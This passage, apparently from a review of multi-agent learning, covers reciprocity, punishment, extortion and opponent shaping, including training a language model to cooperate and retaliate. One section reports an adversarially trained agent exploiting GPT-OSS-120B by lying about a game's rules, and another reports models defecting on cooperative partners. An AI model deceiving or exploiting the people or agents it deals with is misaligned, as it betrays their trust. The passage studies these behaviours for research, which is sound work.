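(1 − α) × (a low estimate of its total if both players cooperate) + α × (its average total if it cooperates and the partner defects).

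Both quantities come from simulated games between the trained policies, and α sets how lenient the agent is.

They tested this in Fishery, where two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish appear on one side, where they are worth 1 point, and swim to the other, where they mature and are worth 3. Cooperating means leaving young fish for the partner. The agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from exploiting them fully.

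Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that if a partner keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold in the long run, the partner's own average can't exceed the mutual-defection payoff. The proof doesn't limit a partner that defects occasionally but keeps the agent's average above the threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma, with α at 0.05, the threshold would be 2.85 points a round, so a partner could defect in just under 5% of rounds and earn almost 3.1 points a round indefinitely.

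Averaging over the whole game also makes the agent slower to react to defection the longer its partner has cooperated. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, a partner that switches to constant defection would get 6 unpunished rounds before the agent's average fell below 2.85. After 1,000 rounds, it would get 53. The partner can therefore partly control the detection delay by cooperating for longer before it defects.

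When losses depend on luck, an agent may also wait a long time for evidence that its partner is defecting. Peysakhovich and Lerer demonstrated this in a version of the video game Pong. When a player scores, that player gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so cooperating means not trying to score. In a riskier version, the other player loses 20 points, but only one time in ten, so the expected loss is the same. The table gives Safety scores, which measure how well a policy does against a defector, and IncentC scores, which measure how much a partner gains by cooperating with it.

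| Policy | Safety, ordinary Pong | IncentC, ordinary Pong | Safety, risky Pong | IncentC, risky Pong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always cooperates | −18.4 | −12.3 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Watches its own rewards | −4.6 | 3.3 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the reward-watching agent did about as well as amTFT with much less computation. In the risky version, with games of 1,000 steps, it detected defection so late that a partner earned 5.7 points more by defecting than by cooperating. amTFT did not have this problem because it judges an action by its expected effect. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents will need to consider both observed rewards and expected effects.

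A third method trains a neural network to estimate how cooperative a partner is. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, created partners by blending a cooperative and a defecting policy in different proportions. The network was trained only on the two extremes, but it also ranked the blends in between correctly. During play, the agent feeds recent observations to the network, smooths the estimates, and responds with a blend slightly more cooperative than its partner's. This extra cooperation lets two such agents escape mutual defection, but the agent loses a little reward against a partner that never reciprocates.

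The smoothing also delays detection. In Gathering, the fruit-collecting game with a beam, each new estimate gets a weight of 2%, so new behaviour takes about 34 updates to make up half of the agent's estimate. The network itself looks back over 50 steps. Wang and colleagues used no smoothing in their other game, Apple-Pear, in which each player prefers one of two fruits and defects by collecting both. But a defector in that game looks cooperative when it stands next to its own preferred fruit, because it takes the fruit just as a cooperator would.

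Wang and colleagues tested the agent with a partner that switched between full cooperation and full defection at fixed intervals. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the two players together earned more than they would have if the agent had always defected. Beating an unconditional cooperator is easy, because defectors exploit it completely. The network became less accurate when the partner switched quickly, because by the time the agent had adjusted, the partner might have switched again.

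### Training a language model to reciprocate

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* describes a different approach, in which one policy learns both to cooperate and to retaliate. The researchers used three games of ten rounds each.

The first game was the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The researchers called the actions A and B and left out the game's name so that the model couldn't simply recall advice about it.

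In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide 10 hats, 10 books and 10 balls without talking. Each hat, book or ball is worth either 1 or 10 points to each player, depending on its type, and both players can see all the values. Each player states how many of each type it will keep, and if the claims on a type add up to more than 10, the players split it in proportion to their claims. Cooperating means leaving each type to the player who values it more, while a defector claims everything.

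The third, Trust-and-Split, adds messages and private information. Each player secretly receives rock, paper or scissors, and there are 10 coins to divide. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Since neither knows the other's hand, they have to tell each other what they hold, and they may lie. The hands become public at the end of the round. Each player averages 50 points a round if both are honest and the winner of each round takes all the coins, compared with 27.5 if both always claim everything.

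Ordinary reinforcement learning led models from several families to defect in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins. The researchers therefore used Advantage Alignment, a shaping method, to produce agents that are hard to exploit. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) had developed the method for small neural networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*.

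The method changes one quantity in the usual learning rule. An action's advantage is the amount by which it leaves a player better off than that player could expect on average in the same situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if the agent's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at time t with

A¹ₜ + β × γ × A²ₜ × (sum over earlier times k of γᵗ⁻ᵏ × A¹ₖ).

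A¹ₜ is the agent's own advantage at step t, which ordinary training also uses. A²ₜ is the partner's advantage at the same step and measures how much the current move helps or hurts the partner. The sum in brackets adds up the agent's past advantages, which measures how well the game has gone for it so far. The discount γ is below 1, so recent events count for more, and β sets the weight of the entire term added to A¹ₜ.

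The addition is positive when the partner's advantage and the agent's record have the same sign, and negative when their signs differ. Training therefore encourages reciprocity by favouring moves that help the partner if the game has gone well for the agent, and moves that hurt the partner if it has gone badly.

With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the values used for Split No-Comm, an agent whose last two advantages were both −2 has a record of 0.9 × (−2) + 0.81 × (−2) = −3.42. Suppose it then makes a move that loses it 1 point and its partner 2 points. Ordinary training would discourage the move because its advantage is −1. Advantage Alignment adds 0.9 × (−2) × (−3.42), or about 6.2, so the total is about +5.2 and the agent becomes more likely to retaliate this way. If its last two advantages had both been +2, the total would have been about −7.2 and training would have strongly discouraged the move.

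The agents learn to defect as usual if the weight β is too small, but if it is too large, an agent can increase the added term by doing badly itself, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, but the finished agent doesn't need them and plays as an ordinary language model that reads the history of the game.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, eight times from different random seeds. On average, it played half of its games against an earlier version of itself. For comparison in Trust-and-Split, they also trained cooperators to maximise both players' summed reward and defectors to maximise only their own. The table gives average points per round.

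| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two cooperators | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Two defectors | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator, defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent, defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent, cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The defectors exploited the cooperators heavily. An honest player that claims all the coins with a winning hand and none with a losing one would average 25 against a defector, so the trained cooperators gave away more than cooperation required. Against the Advantage Alignment agents, the result was mostly a breakdown of cooperation, with a little exploitation. These agents scored only 1.3 points below mutual defection, and the defectors gained only 2.5 points over it. A cooperator earned 37.1 against the same agents, so defecting was a poor choice.

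Split No-Comm gave a similar result. When paired with a defector, unconditional cooperators earned 68.3 and the defector earned 141.7, while Advantage Alignment agents earned 82.0 and the defector earned 86.5. Two defectors would have earned 82.5 each. When paired with copies of themselves, Advantage Alignment agents averaged 109.8, about 86% of the best possible result. In the prisoner's dilemma, their only notable loss to a defector was in the first round, as with tit-for-tat.

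The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the added term, every run ended in defection, even though the agents still played against their past versions. Without the past versions, agents ended up defecting in Split No-Comm but still cooperated in the other two games. Varied partners can therefore help an agent learn to reciprocate, but here they weren't enough without a learning rule that favoured retaliation.

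Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma, but it didn't produce reliable cooperation in the other two games, even though the instructions explained what cooperating and defecting meant in them.

### Training a new agent to find a weakness

A fixed defector tries only one way of exploiting its partner. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* therefore runs a harder test, which freezes one agent and trains a new one to earn as much as possible against it. The new agent may learn to exploit any weakness the frozen agent has.

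Their first target was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, playing Trust-and-Split at low reasoning effort. The new agent began to exploit it after about 50 training steps, and the gap between their rewards kept growing. One of the agent's tricks was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and in an example conversation it spent its reasoning on arithmetic instead of checking the claim. A similar attack worked on GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, though the researchers ran that test only once.

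When they froze an Advantage Alignment agent instead, the new agent learned to cooperate with it. Lerer and Peysakhovich had found the same when training a selfish agent against amTFT. The newer result is more impressive because the attacker could also use language and still found nothing better than cooperation.

The comparison with GPT-OSS-120B isn't quite even, however. The Advantage Alignment agent had spent its whole training on this game, and that practice alone might have taught it which hand wins. GPT-OSS-120B had no such practice and little time to reason. The test shows that a much larger model can be easy to exploit, but not how much of the difference between the two comes from reciprocity.

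It also gives no guarantee like the one for tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. The new agent failed to find a profitable way to cheat, but a stronger agent, or one trained for longer, might find one.

Some training runs also failed, which the averages don't show. In both Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, 2 of the 8 seeds turned greedy, and in the prisoner's dilemma one seed was unstable. If the two greedy agents in Trust-and-Split earned 27.5 with their own copies, the other six averaged about 46, compared with the reported average of 41.6 for all eight. A developer who trained only one agent this way on either of the two Split games would have had a one in four chance of getting a defector.

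These failures may explain the apparent mild exploitation of unconditional cooperators in Trust-and-Split, where the Advantage Alignment agents earned 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1. If the two greedy agents did as well as the trained defectors, they would account for the whole gap, and the other six would have earned about as much as their partners. In Split No-Comm, the same correction narrows the gap from 134 against 102.7 to roughly 131 against 114, so the successful agents there probably did exploit cooperators. Such agents would resist neutral drift towards unconditional cooperation, but they would be unfair to unconditional cooperators.

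All the successful runs used Qwen-2.5 models. When the researchers tried the same settings on Olmo3 7B Instruct, all three runs broke down and the model began producing malformed text. They hadn't tuned the settings for that model, so the failure may be fixable. They also tested only two-player games, where an agent always knows whom to punish. The formula extends to more players, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version that sums the added term over all the other agents.

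More recent language models may be harder to exploit even without this training. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers and suppliers who agreed a contract and could then break it. Against a partner that defected at once, the models reciprocated in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games. Such a partner is the easiest kind to detect, so this is weak evidence about how they would handle one that cooperates first and defects later. When the partner cooperated, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as suppliers, increased their profits by defecting in up to 42% of games.

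## Free-riders in groups, where withdrawal also hurts cooperators

In a pair, a reciprocator can stop a defector's gains and raise its own payoff by defecting too. In a group, withdrawing also takes benefits away from members who are still cooperating. Suppose five players each decide whether to contribute 1 point to a shared project, and each contribution returns 0.6 points to every player, including the contributor. If m players contribute, each contributor earns 0.6m − 1 and each free-rider earns 0.6m.

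| Number contributing | Each contributor | Each free-rider |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 | 2.0 | – |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A contribution gives the group 3 points in total but leaves the contributor 0.4 points worse off after it gets its own share back. A player therefore earns 0.4 more by free-riding, whatever the others do. If one player free-rides, it earns 2.4 and the other four earn 1.4 each. The four can keep contributing and let the free-rider exploit them, or they can all stop. If they stop, everyone earns 0, so the free-rider loses 2.4 points a round and the four contributors lose 5.6 between them.

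With only two players and the same returns, a lone contributor would earn −0.4 and could raise that to 0 by stopping. In the group of five, contributors still earn more than 0 when three of the five free-ride, so they can earn more by tolerating exploitation than by ending it.

Contributors do no better by stopping one at a time. The first to stop gains 0.4 and takes 0.6 from each of the other four players. Only one of those four is the free-rider, so three quarters of the harm falls on cooperators. The punisher looks to them like a second free-rider, so withdrawal can spread through the group.

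The threat of withdrawal can still deter a player that responds to it. If each player contributes only when all the others did in the last round, a free-rider earns 2.4 once and then nothing. Steady contribution earns 2/(1 − w) in total, where w is the chance of another round, so contributing is the better choice once w reaches 1/6. But the threat has no effect on an unconditional free-rider, and carrying it out leaves the cooperators with nothing too.

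A more tolerant rule avoids this collapse but can be exploited. If each player contributes as long as at least three others did, one member can free-ride forever, because each of the four contributors still sees three others contributing. Every member would like to be the free-rider, who gets 2.4 points a round at the others' expense, but a second free-rider would make the remaining contributors stop.

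### Punishing only the free-rider

Sanctioning only the free-rider avoids the harm that withdrawal does to the other players. Free-riding gains 0.4 a round, so a fine of 0.5 leaves the free-rider with 1.9, less than the 2.0 it would have earned by contributing. If the fine works like the beam in Cleanup and Harvest, where the punisher loses 1 for every 50 it takes from the target, the punisher loses 0.01 and earns 1.39, while the other contributors earn 1.40. Economists call this a second-order free-rider problem, because everyone gains if somebody punishes, but each player would rather somebody else do it.

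The temptation to leave punishment to others is tiny here, but it grows as the punisher has to give up more points. If the punisher lost as many points as it took away, it would earn 0.9. If the fine made the free-rider contribute, the punisher would still recover its loss within a round, because a new contribution is worth 0.6 a round to every member. If the free-rider never changed, the punisher would keep losing points and the group would gain nothing, since the fined points go to nobody.

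A fine therefore works only on a co-player that learns or otherwise responds to it. A free-rider whose frozen policy doesn't respond to fines would keep picking apples however many points it lost. In the Melting Pot version of Cleanup, a hit instead removes the target from the game for 50 steps. This limits what even a frozen free-rider can collect, but it doesn't get the river cleaned.

Mu and colleagues mention two other remedies: formal contracts and rewards that agents pay one another. In the five-player game, a payment of more than 0.4 per contribution would make contributing the better choice, but someone would have to fund it.

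### Rewards that penalise inequality

Agents that can punish still need a reason to do it. Hughes and colleagues provided one by adding a dislike of unequal outcomes to each agent's reward, adapting a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed for people. Agent i's reward at each step becomes

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is its reward from the game, N is the number of players, and the sums run over all the other players j. The quantity e is a running total of a player's recent rewards. At each step the old total shrinks by a fixed factor and the new reward goes on top. Agents need this total because players earn their rewards at different moments, and comparing single steps would mean little.

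The weight α sets how much an agent dislikes earning less reward than others, and β sets how much it dislikes earning more. Hughes and colleagues loosely compare these dislikes to envy and guilt.

We can work out the effect of guilt in the five-player game by using the payoffs of a single round instead of the running totals. When the other four contribute, a guilty free-rider is 1 point ahead of each of them and loses β, so it prefers to contribute if β is above 0.4. When only three others contribute, the penalty falls to 0.75β, so β has to be above 0.53. An agent with β = 0.5 would therefore contribute in a fully cooperative group but stop as soon as one member began to free-ride. Guilt makes the agent a conditional cooperator, and how many free-riders it tolerates depends on β.

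Now take an envious contributor with α = 5 in a group with one free-rider. It is 1 point behind one player, so envy subtracts 5/4 = 1.25 from its 1.4 points and leaves 0.15. If it stops contributing, it earns 1.8 and nobody is ahead of it. Withdrawing therefore gains it 1.65, compared with 0.4 without envy. An envious agent that cannot fine the free-rider would be quicker to withdraw than a selfish one.

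Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Such a small β can matter in a long game because the running totals accumulate. If the totals shrank by 5% a step, for example, a steady lead of 1 point a step would build up to 20 points, and a β of 0.05 would cancel it. The researchers trained groups of five, with these results:

| | Guilty agents (averse to being ahead) | Envious agents (averse to being behind) |
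|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Much higher return, if enough of the group is guilty | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement when all five are guilty | Large improvement, even with one envious agent in five |

In Cleanup, two agents in each group of five guilty agents eventually cleaned large amounts of waste regularly. Cleaning produces apples for the others, so a guilty agent can quickly reduce its lead by cleaning. Envy doesn't encourage cleaning in this way. An envious agent can fine a free-rider in the apple field, but the fine doesn't teach the free-rider to go to the river.

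In Harvest, cooperation means not picking certain apples, so a fine that arrives just as a player overharvests discourages the behavior that harms the group. One envious agent could police the whole group this way. It lost reward each time it fined a player, while all five players benefited from the apples that survived. Hughes and colleagues call the result grossly inefficient because of the losses to fines, although the group still earned more than selfish agents did.

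Delaying the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest eliminated the benefit. Selfish learners struggle to connect an apple picked now with a shortage hundreds of steps later, and the inequality penalty gives them a much earlier signal.

Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", citing as evidence that cooperation needed a largely guilty group. That evidence fits both exploitation, where a few guilty agents clean for everyone else, and a breakdown, where guilty agents stop cleaning when too few others do, as in the calculation above. We would need to know what each type earned in mixed groups to tell which occurred. All the agents also trained together, as did the imitators of Eccles and colleagues, so the results don't show how either type would act with an unfamiliar free-rider.

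### Prosocial agents among unfamiliar free-riders

Each Melting Pot test scenario puts trained agents in a familiar game with a "background population" of bots they have never encountered. The trained agents can't update their weights during the test, and the score is the average reward of those agents only.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* trained agents with three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a prosocial version in which all the players shared their rewards during training. The prosocial agents are not reciprocators, because nothing in their training specifically rewarded them for withdrawing from defectors, and they trained only with one another. Their results therefore show what happens to agents trained for the common good, but provide little evidence about conditional cooperation.

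Three of the games have scenarios with a minority of defectors. Clean Up has seven players, and the bots in this scenario never clean. Commons Harvest: Open, a version of Harvest, has sixteen players, and its bots overharvest and often fire their beams. In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, eight players pick up "cooperate" and "defect" tokens and then confront one another. The payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, depending on the mix of tokens each player carries. The table gives scores for V-MPO, the algorithm with the best average across the suite.

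| Game and co-players | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean Up, training group | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Clean Up, 3 of 7 players free-ride | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Harvest, training group | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Harvest, 2 of 16 overharvest | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Harvest, 6 of 16 overharvest | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, training group | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 2 of 8 defect | 7.0 | 6.2 |

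With the other two algorithms, prosocial agents did better than selfish agents in the same rows of the table as before, and worse in the same rows. They lost most of their reward when free-riders joined, but whether they would have done better as selfish agents depended on the game and the number of free-riders. In Clean Up, they still earned something while selfish agents earned nothing. In Harvest, they earned more than selfish agents when the group had two greedy players, but less when it had six.

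Free-riding explains only part of the drop in Clean Up. The prosocial agents seem to have divided the work in training, since a group of seven copies of one agent earned only 13.5. The test draws each tested agent at random from the seven that trained together, so a group may have too few cleaners. For example, if two of the seven had become cleaners, four random draws would include neither 26% of the time.

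The rules of the prisoner's dilemma increase the damage defectors do. After each encounter, the player with the lower payoff loses its tokens and drops out for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps, while the winner keeps its tokens. A defector that exploits a cooperator can therefore move straight on to another. This helps explain how two defectors in a group of eight could reduce the prosocial agents' payoffs below the level of mutual defection.

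Scoring only the tested agents makes it hard to tell exploitation from breakdown. In the Harvest scenario with six greedy bots, the ten prosocial agents collected about 134 apples in total, or 13.4 each. If the whole group collected the same total as a group of sixteen selfish agents, the bots got about 21 each. The bots would then have exploited the prosocial agents in a group that was also close to breakdown.

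The researchers measured the bots' rewards in other scenarios, and on average the bots earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. But the researchers left out every scenario in which the tested agents were the majority, including all the free-rider scenarios in the table.

A different layout protected selfish agents better than prosocial training did. In Commons Harvest: Closed, apples grow in rooms that one player can defend by firing at anyone who enters. Selfish V-MPO agents averaged 99.4 in training on this map, against 16.3 on the open one, and still scored 91.4 with six hostile bots among the sixteen players. A player that can keep others out has no reason to strip its own trees. This remedy isn't available in Clean Up, where all players depend on the same river.

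### Reciprocators as the unfamiliar co-players

In other Melting Pot scenarios, the bots are the conditional cooperators. In one prisoner's dilemma scenario, a single tested agent joins seven bots that cooperate until partners have defected on them twice. The bots then try to defect on everyone, including one another, for the rest of the episode. In a stricter version, they do this after one defection.

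| One visitor among seven bots | Selfish visitor | Prosocial visitor | Agent trained against these bots |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bots retaliate after two defections | 33–52 | 8–10 | 61 |
| Bots retaliate after one defection | 24–33 | 8–9 | 37 |

The ranges cover the three algorithms. Selfish agents earned only about 7 in their own groups, so they did far better among reciprocators. A visitor earns 4 points per defection, so it would earn roughly 56 by defecting twice on each of seven bots, or 28 by defecting once on each. The agents trained specifically against these bots scored 61 and 37, not far from those figures. Each bot learns only from its own encounters, so the visitor can exploit every one of them before they have all turned against it, and the small loss that this delay causes in a pair is seven times as large for the group.

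The designers thought the best plan was probably to cooperate until near the end of the episode and then defect. The scores don't show whether the successful visitors did this or defected throughout. The prosocial scores are a poor guide to what cooperation would earn, because the same agents scored only about 6 among bots that always cooperated. Something else must have kept their scores low, perhaps the rule that when two players tie, the one who didn't start the encounter drops out.

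In Clean Up, the reciprocating bots watch how many others are at the river. The "suspicious" kind cleans only while at least two others do. If a group has two such bots, two of the tested agents must start cleaning before the bots join in. One agent can then leave, because each bot still sees the remaining agent and the other bot cleaning. If the last agent leaves too, both bots stop, and two agents must clean again to restart them.

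A single suspicious bot is harder to deal with. It joins two tested agents at the river, making three cleaners, though two would usually be more efficient. If one of the agents returns to the apples, the bot sees only one other cleaner and leaves too, so only one cleaner remains. The group therefore has to keep a surplus cleaner at the river to keep the bot cleaning. Conditional cooperation can make a group less efficient even when nobody is trying to free-ride.

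Prosocial V-MPO agents averaged 271.7 with the pair of suspicious bots, compared with 81.8 for selfish ones. The tested agents were again not reciprocators. The prosocial agents did well because they cleaned without waiting for others to start, a habit that free-riders can exploit.

*Melting Pot 2.0* expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios, and a later contest used it to compare entries from 23 teams. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed results from the contest's 51 unseen scenarios. They labelled each scenario with the cooperative abilities it seemed to require, then used a statistical model to estimate those abilities for each entry.

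The leading entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that required none of these abilities, and some lower-scoring entries seemed better at cooperating. The winner reportedly used a hard-coded policy tailored to particular games. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that their labels need refining, so the estimates for individual entries are uncertain. Still, a high average score in the contest is weak evidence that an agent can both cooperate with a group and cope with its free-riders.

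### Groups with unequal incentives

Penalizing inequality relies on the assumption that a player who earns more is cooperating less. The assumption fails when players differ in what they can earn. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, tested this in a ten-player version of Harvest, where an apple was worth 1.5 points to five players and 0.5 to the other five.

Suppose all ten pick 10 apples each. The five who get more points per apple earn 15 points each and the other five earn 5, although everyone has behaved identically. With α = 5, as in the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, each lower earner would be 10 points behind five others, so its penalty would be 5/9 × 50, or about 28 points, more than five times what it earned.

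In training, lower-reward agents with the standard inequality penalty stopped moving, and the higher-reward agents took the remaining apples. The researchers also tried social value orientation, which rewards an agent for keeping a chosen balance between its own reward and the others' average. When the target was equality, the lower-reward agents fired mainly at the higher-reward ones, because removing them from play narrowed the gap. Under both methods, unequal rewards led agents to stop cooperating or to punish cooperators.

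Demir and colleagues corrected this by comparing each agent with its own record. They rescaled the running total of an agent's rewards to

(current total − lowest total so far) / (highest total so far − lowest total so far),

so that every agent's score lies between 0 and 1. They also let designers give more weight to fairness for agents with more influence over the game, and had agents learn about the others' scores only from players they could see. With all three changes, both groups of agents cooperated, the targeted attacks stopped, and the apples lasted longer than under the original methods. In a version of Coins with unequal rewards, the corrected inequality penalty led both players to collect only their own coins.

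These agents trained together and never met an unfamiliar free-rider, and the rescaling could make one harder to detect. In Cleanup, a steady free-rider would stay near the top of its own range, but so would a steady cleaner that always earned much less. Both would score close to 1, so the formula would show almost no inequality between them. Demir and colleagues didn't test Cleanup, so it is unclear how much this would matter. A group with unequal incentives may need to observe who does the work as well as who gets the rewards.

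## How a shaper extorts a partner that keeps learning

An extortioner gains most from a partner that keeps adjusting its behaviour to raise its own payoff, because such a partner will learn to cooperate even on bad terms. A constant defector, by contrast, gains most from a partner that never changes.

### The arithmetic of extortion

William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson published the basic result in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012). In a long repeated prisoner's dilemma, one player can force a fixed linear relation between the two average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Game theorists call the strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies. An extortioner enforces

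(own payoff − 1) = χ × (partner's payoff − 1),

where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. For each point the partner earns above 1, the extortioner earns χ points above 1.

The extortioner only has to remember the last round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and χ = 3, it can calculate its probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes by dividing (own payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1) by 26, then adding 1 if it cooperated in that round.

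| Last round | Payoffs (extortioner, partner) | Value before dividing | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the partner defected | 0, 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each value, divided by 26, is the expected change in the extortioner's cooperation from one round to the next. Over a long game these changes must cancel out, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. The values therefore average zero, so the extortioner's average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as its partner's does.

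Suppose the partner cooperates at a fixed rate. The two players then earn, per round:

| Partner cooperates in | Partner earns | Extortioner earns |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% of rounds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| 100% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

The partner's payoff rises all the way up the table, so a learner that makes small changes and keeps those that raise its payoff will end up cooperating in every round. It then earns 1.91, which is better than mutual defection but much less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. The extortioner earns 3.73 by defecting in 4 rounds out of 11.

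Tit-for-tat doesn't give in to this strategy. It keeps the two players' long-run payoffs equal, but the extortioner's gain must be three times its partner's, so both gains must be zero and both players end up with a payoff of 1. If both start by cooperating, they reach permanent mutual defection after about nine rounds on average, because neither cooperates again once both have defected.

Extortion therefore works only on a partner that adapts. Against a fixed reciprocator, cooperation breaks down, and the extortioner too loses the 3 points a round it could have had by reciprocating. When a partner resists, the extortioner loses more than the partner does. If the partner cooperates half the time instead of always, it loses 0.39 points a round and the extortioner loses 1.16.

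### Predicting the partner's next update

Press and Dyson's extortioner works out its strategy in advance from the payoffs. A learning agent can arrive at similar behaviour by predicting how its partner will learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the best-known method for doing this.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' policies, each reduced to a single number, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. A naive learner changes θ₁ by δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁, where δ is its step size. LOLA instead tries to raise the payoff it will get after its partner's next update. It assumes that the partner is a naive learner with step size η, which will change θ₂ by η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂. It then differentiates through that step, calculating how a change in its own policy would alter the partner's update. The LOLA update is

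change in θ₁ = δ × [ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂) ].

A naive learner uses only the first term. In the second term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the agent gains when its partner's policy shifts, and ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ measures how much the agent can change the partner's incentive to shift. For neural networks with many weights, the same formula holds with vectors and a matrix in place of single numbers.

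A small example shows how the second term produces reciprocity. Cooperating costs 0.5 and gives the other player 1. The LOLA agent returns cooperation with probability r and never cooperates after a defection, while its partner cooperates in a share y of rounds. Their average payoffs are

agent: y − 0.5ry

partner: ry − 0.5y.

The partner gains from cooperating more only if r is above 0.5. A naive learner would lower r, because returning cooperation costs it 0.5y for each unit of r. LOLA's update for r, apart from the step size δ, is

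−0.5y + η × (1 − 0.5r).

Suppose η = 0.7 and LOLA starts with r = 0 against a partner that cooperates in 20% of rounds. The update is −0.1 + 0.7 = +0.6, so LOLA begins to reciprocate even though this lowers its immediate payoff. Once r passes 0.5, the partner learns to cooperate more. When the partner always cooperates, the update falls to zero at r ≈ 0.57. LOLA then returns just enough cooperation to keep the partner cooperating, and earns 0.71 a round while the partner earns 0.07. Each would earn 0.5 if both always cooperated. With η = 1, LOLA would settle at r = 1 and share the gain equally, so the split depends on how far LOLA expects its partner to move.

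Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, where mutual cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection −2. The table shows average payoffs per round when the agents could calculate their gradients exactly. Second-order LOLA assumes its partner is using LOLA rather than learning naively.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---:|---:|
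| Two naive learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA, naive learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA, second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

Against a naive learner, LOLA scored 0.72 above the mutual-defection payoff, and the learner scored 0.46 above it. LOLA's gain was about 1.6 times the learner's, which is a mild form of extortion.

In self-play over 50 training runs, LOLA agents played like tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners. When LOLA agents had to estimate the gradients from experience, they did so only 66% of the time, but their payoff still averaged −1.17 a round. LOLA also earned the highest average payoff in a round-robin tournament of prisoner's dilemmas against four other learning algorithms. In Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, while naive learners took either colour indiscriminately.

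LOLA got these results by using the exact weights of its partner's policy, which is unusual access. Foerster and colleagues also tried a version that inferred the policy from the partner's behaviour, and in Coins its share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%. A LOLA agent would probably be less effective than the payoff table suggests against a partner whose weights and learning rule it doesn't know.

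The paper also considers whether another agent could exploit LOLA. A naive learner that switches to LOLA raises its payoff from −1.99 to −1.28 against another naive learner and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA agent. An agent that switches from LOLA to second-order LOLA lowers its payoff against a LOLA agent from −1.04 to −1.17, and lowers its partner's payoff too. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that agents would not be drawn into an arms race of ever higher orders.

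That is reassuring only about attackers that improve their policy by small local steps, as second-order LOLA does. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an adversary that searched more widely could exploit LOLA, but they expected that some such adversary could unless LOLA was itself an equilibrium among learning rules. Later researchers built shapers that search more widely and tested them on LOLA agents.

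### Shaping over many updates

LOLA looks only one update ahead, so it can miss a plan that lowers its reward for several updates but raises it later. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) trained agents to plan further ahead with a method called Shaper, which treats the partner's entire course of learning as a single game.

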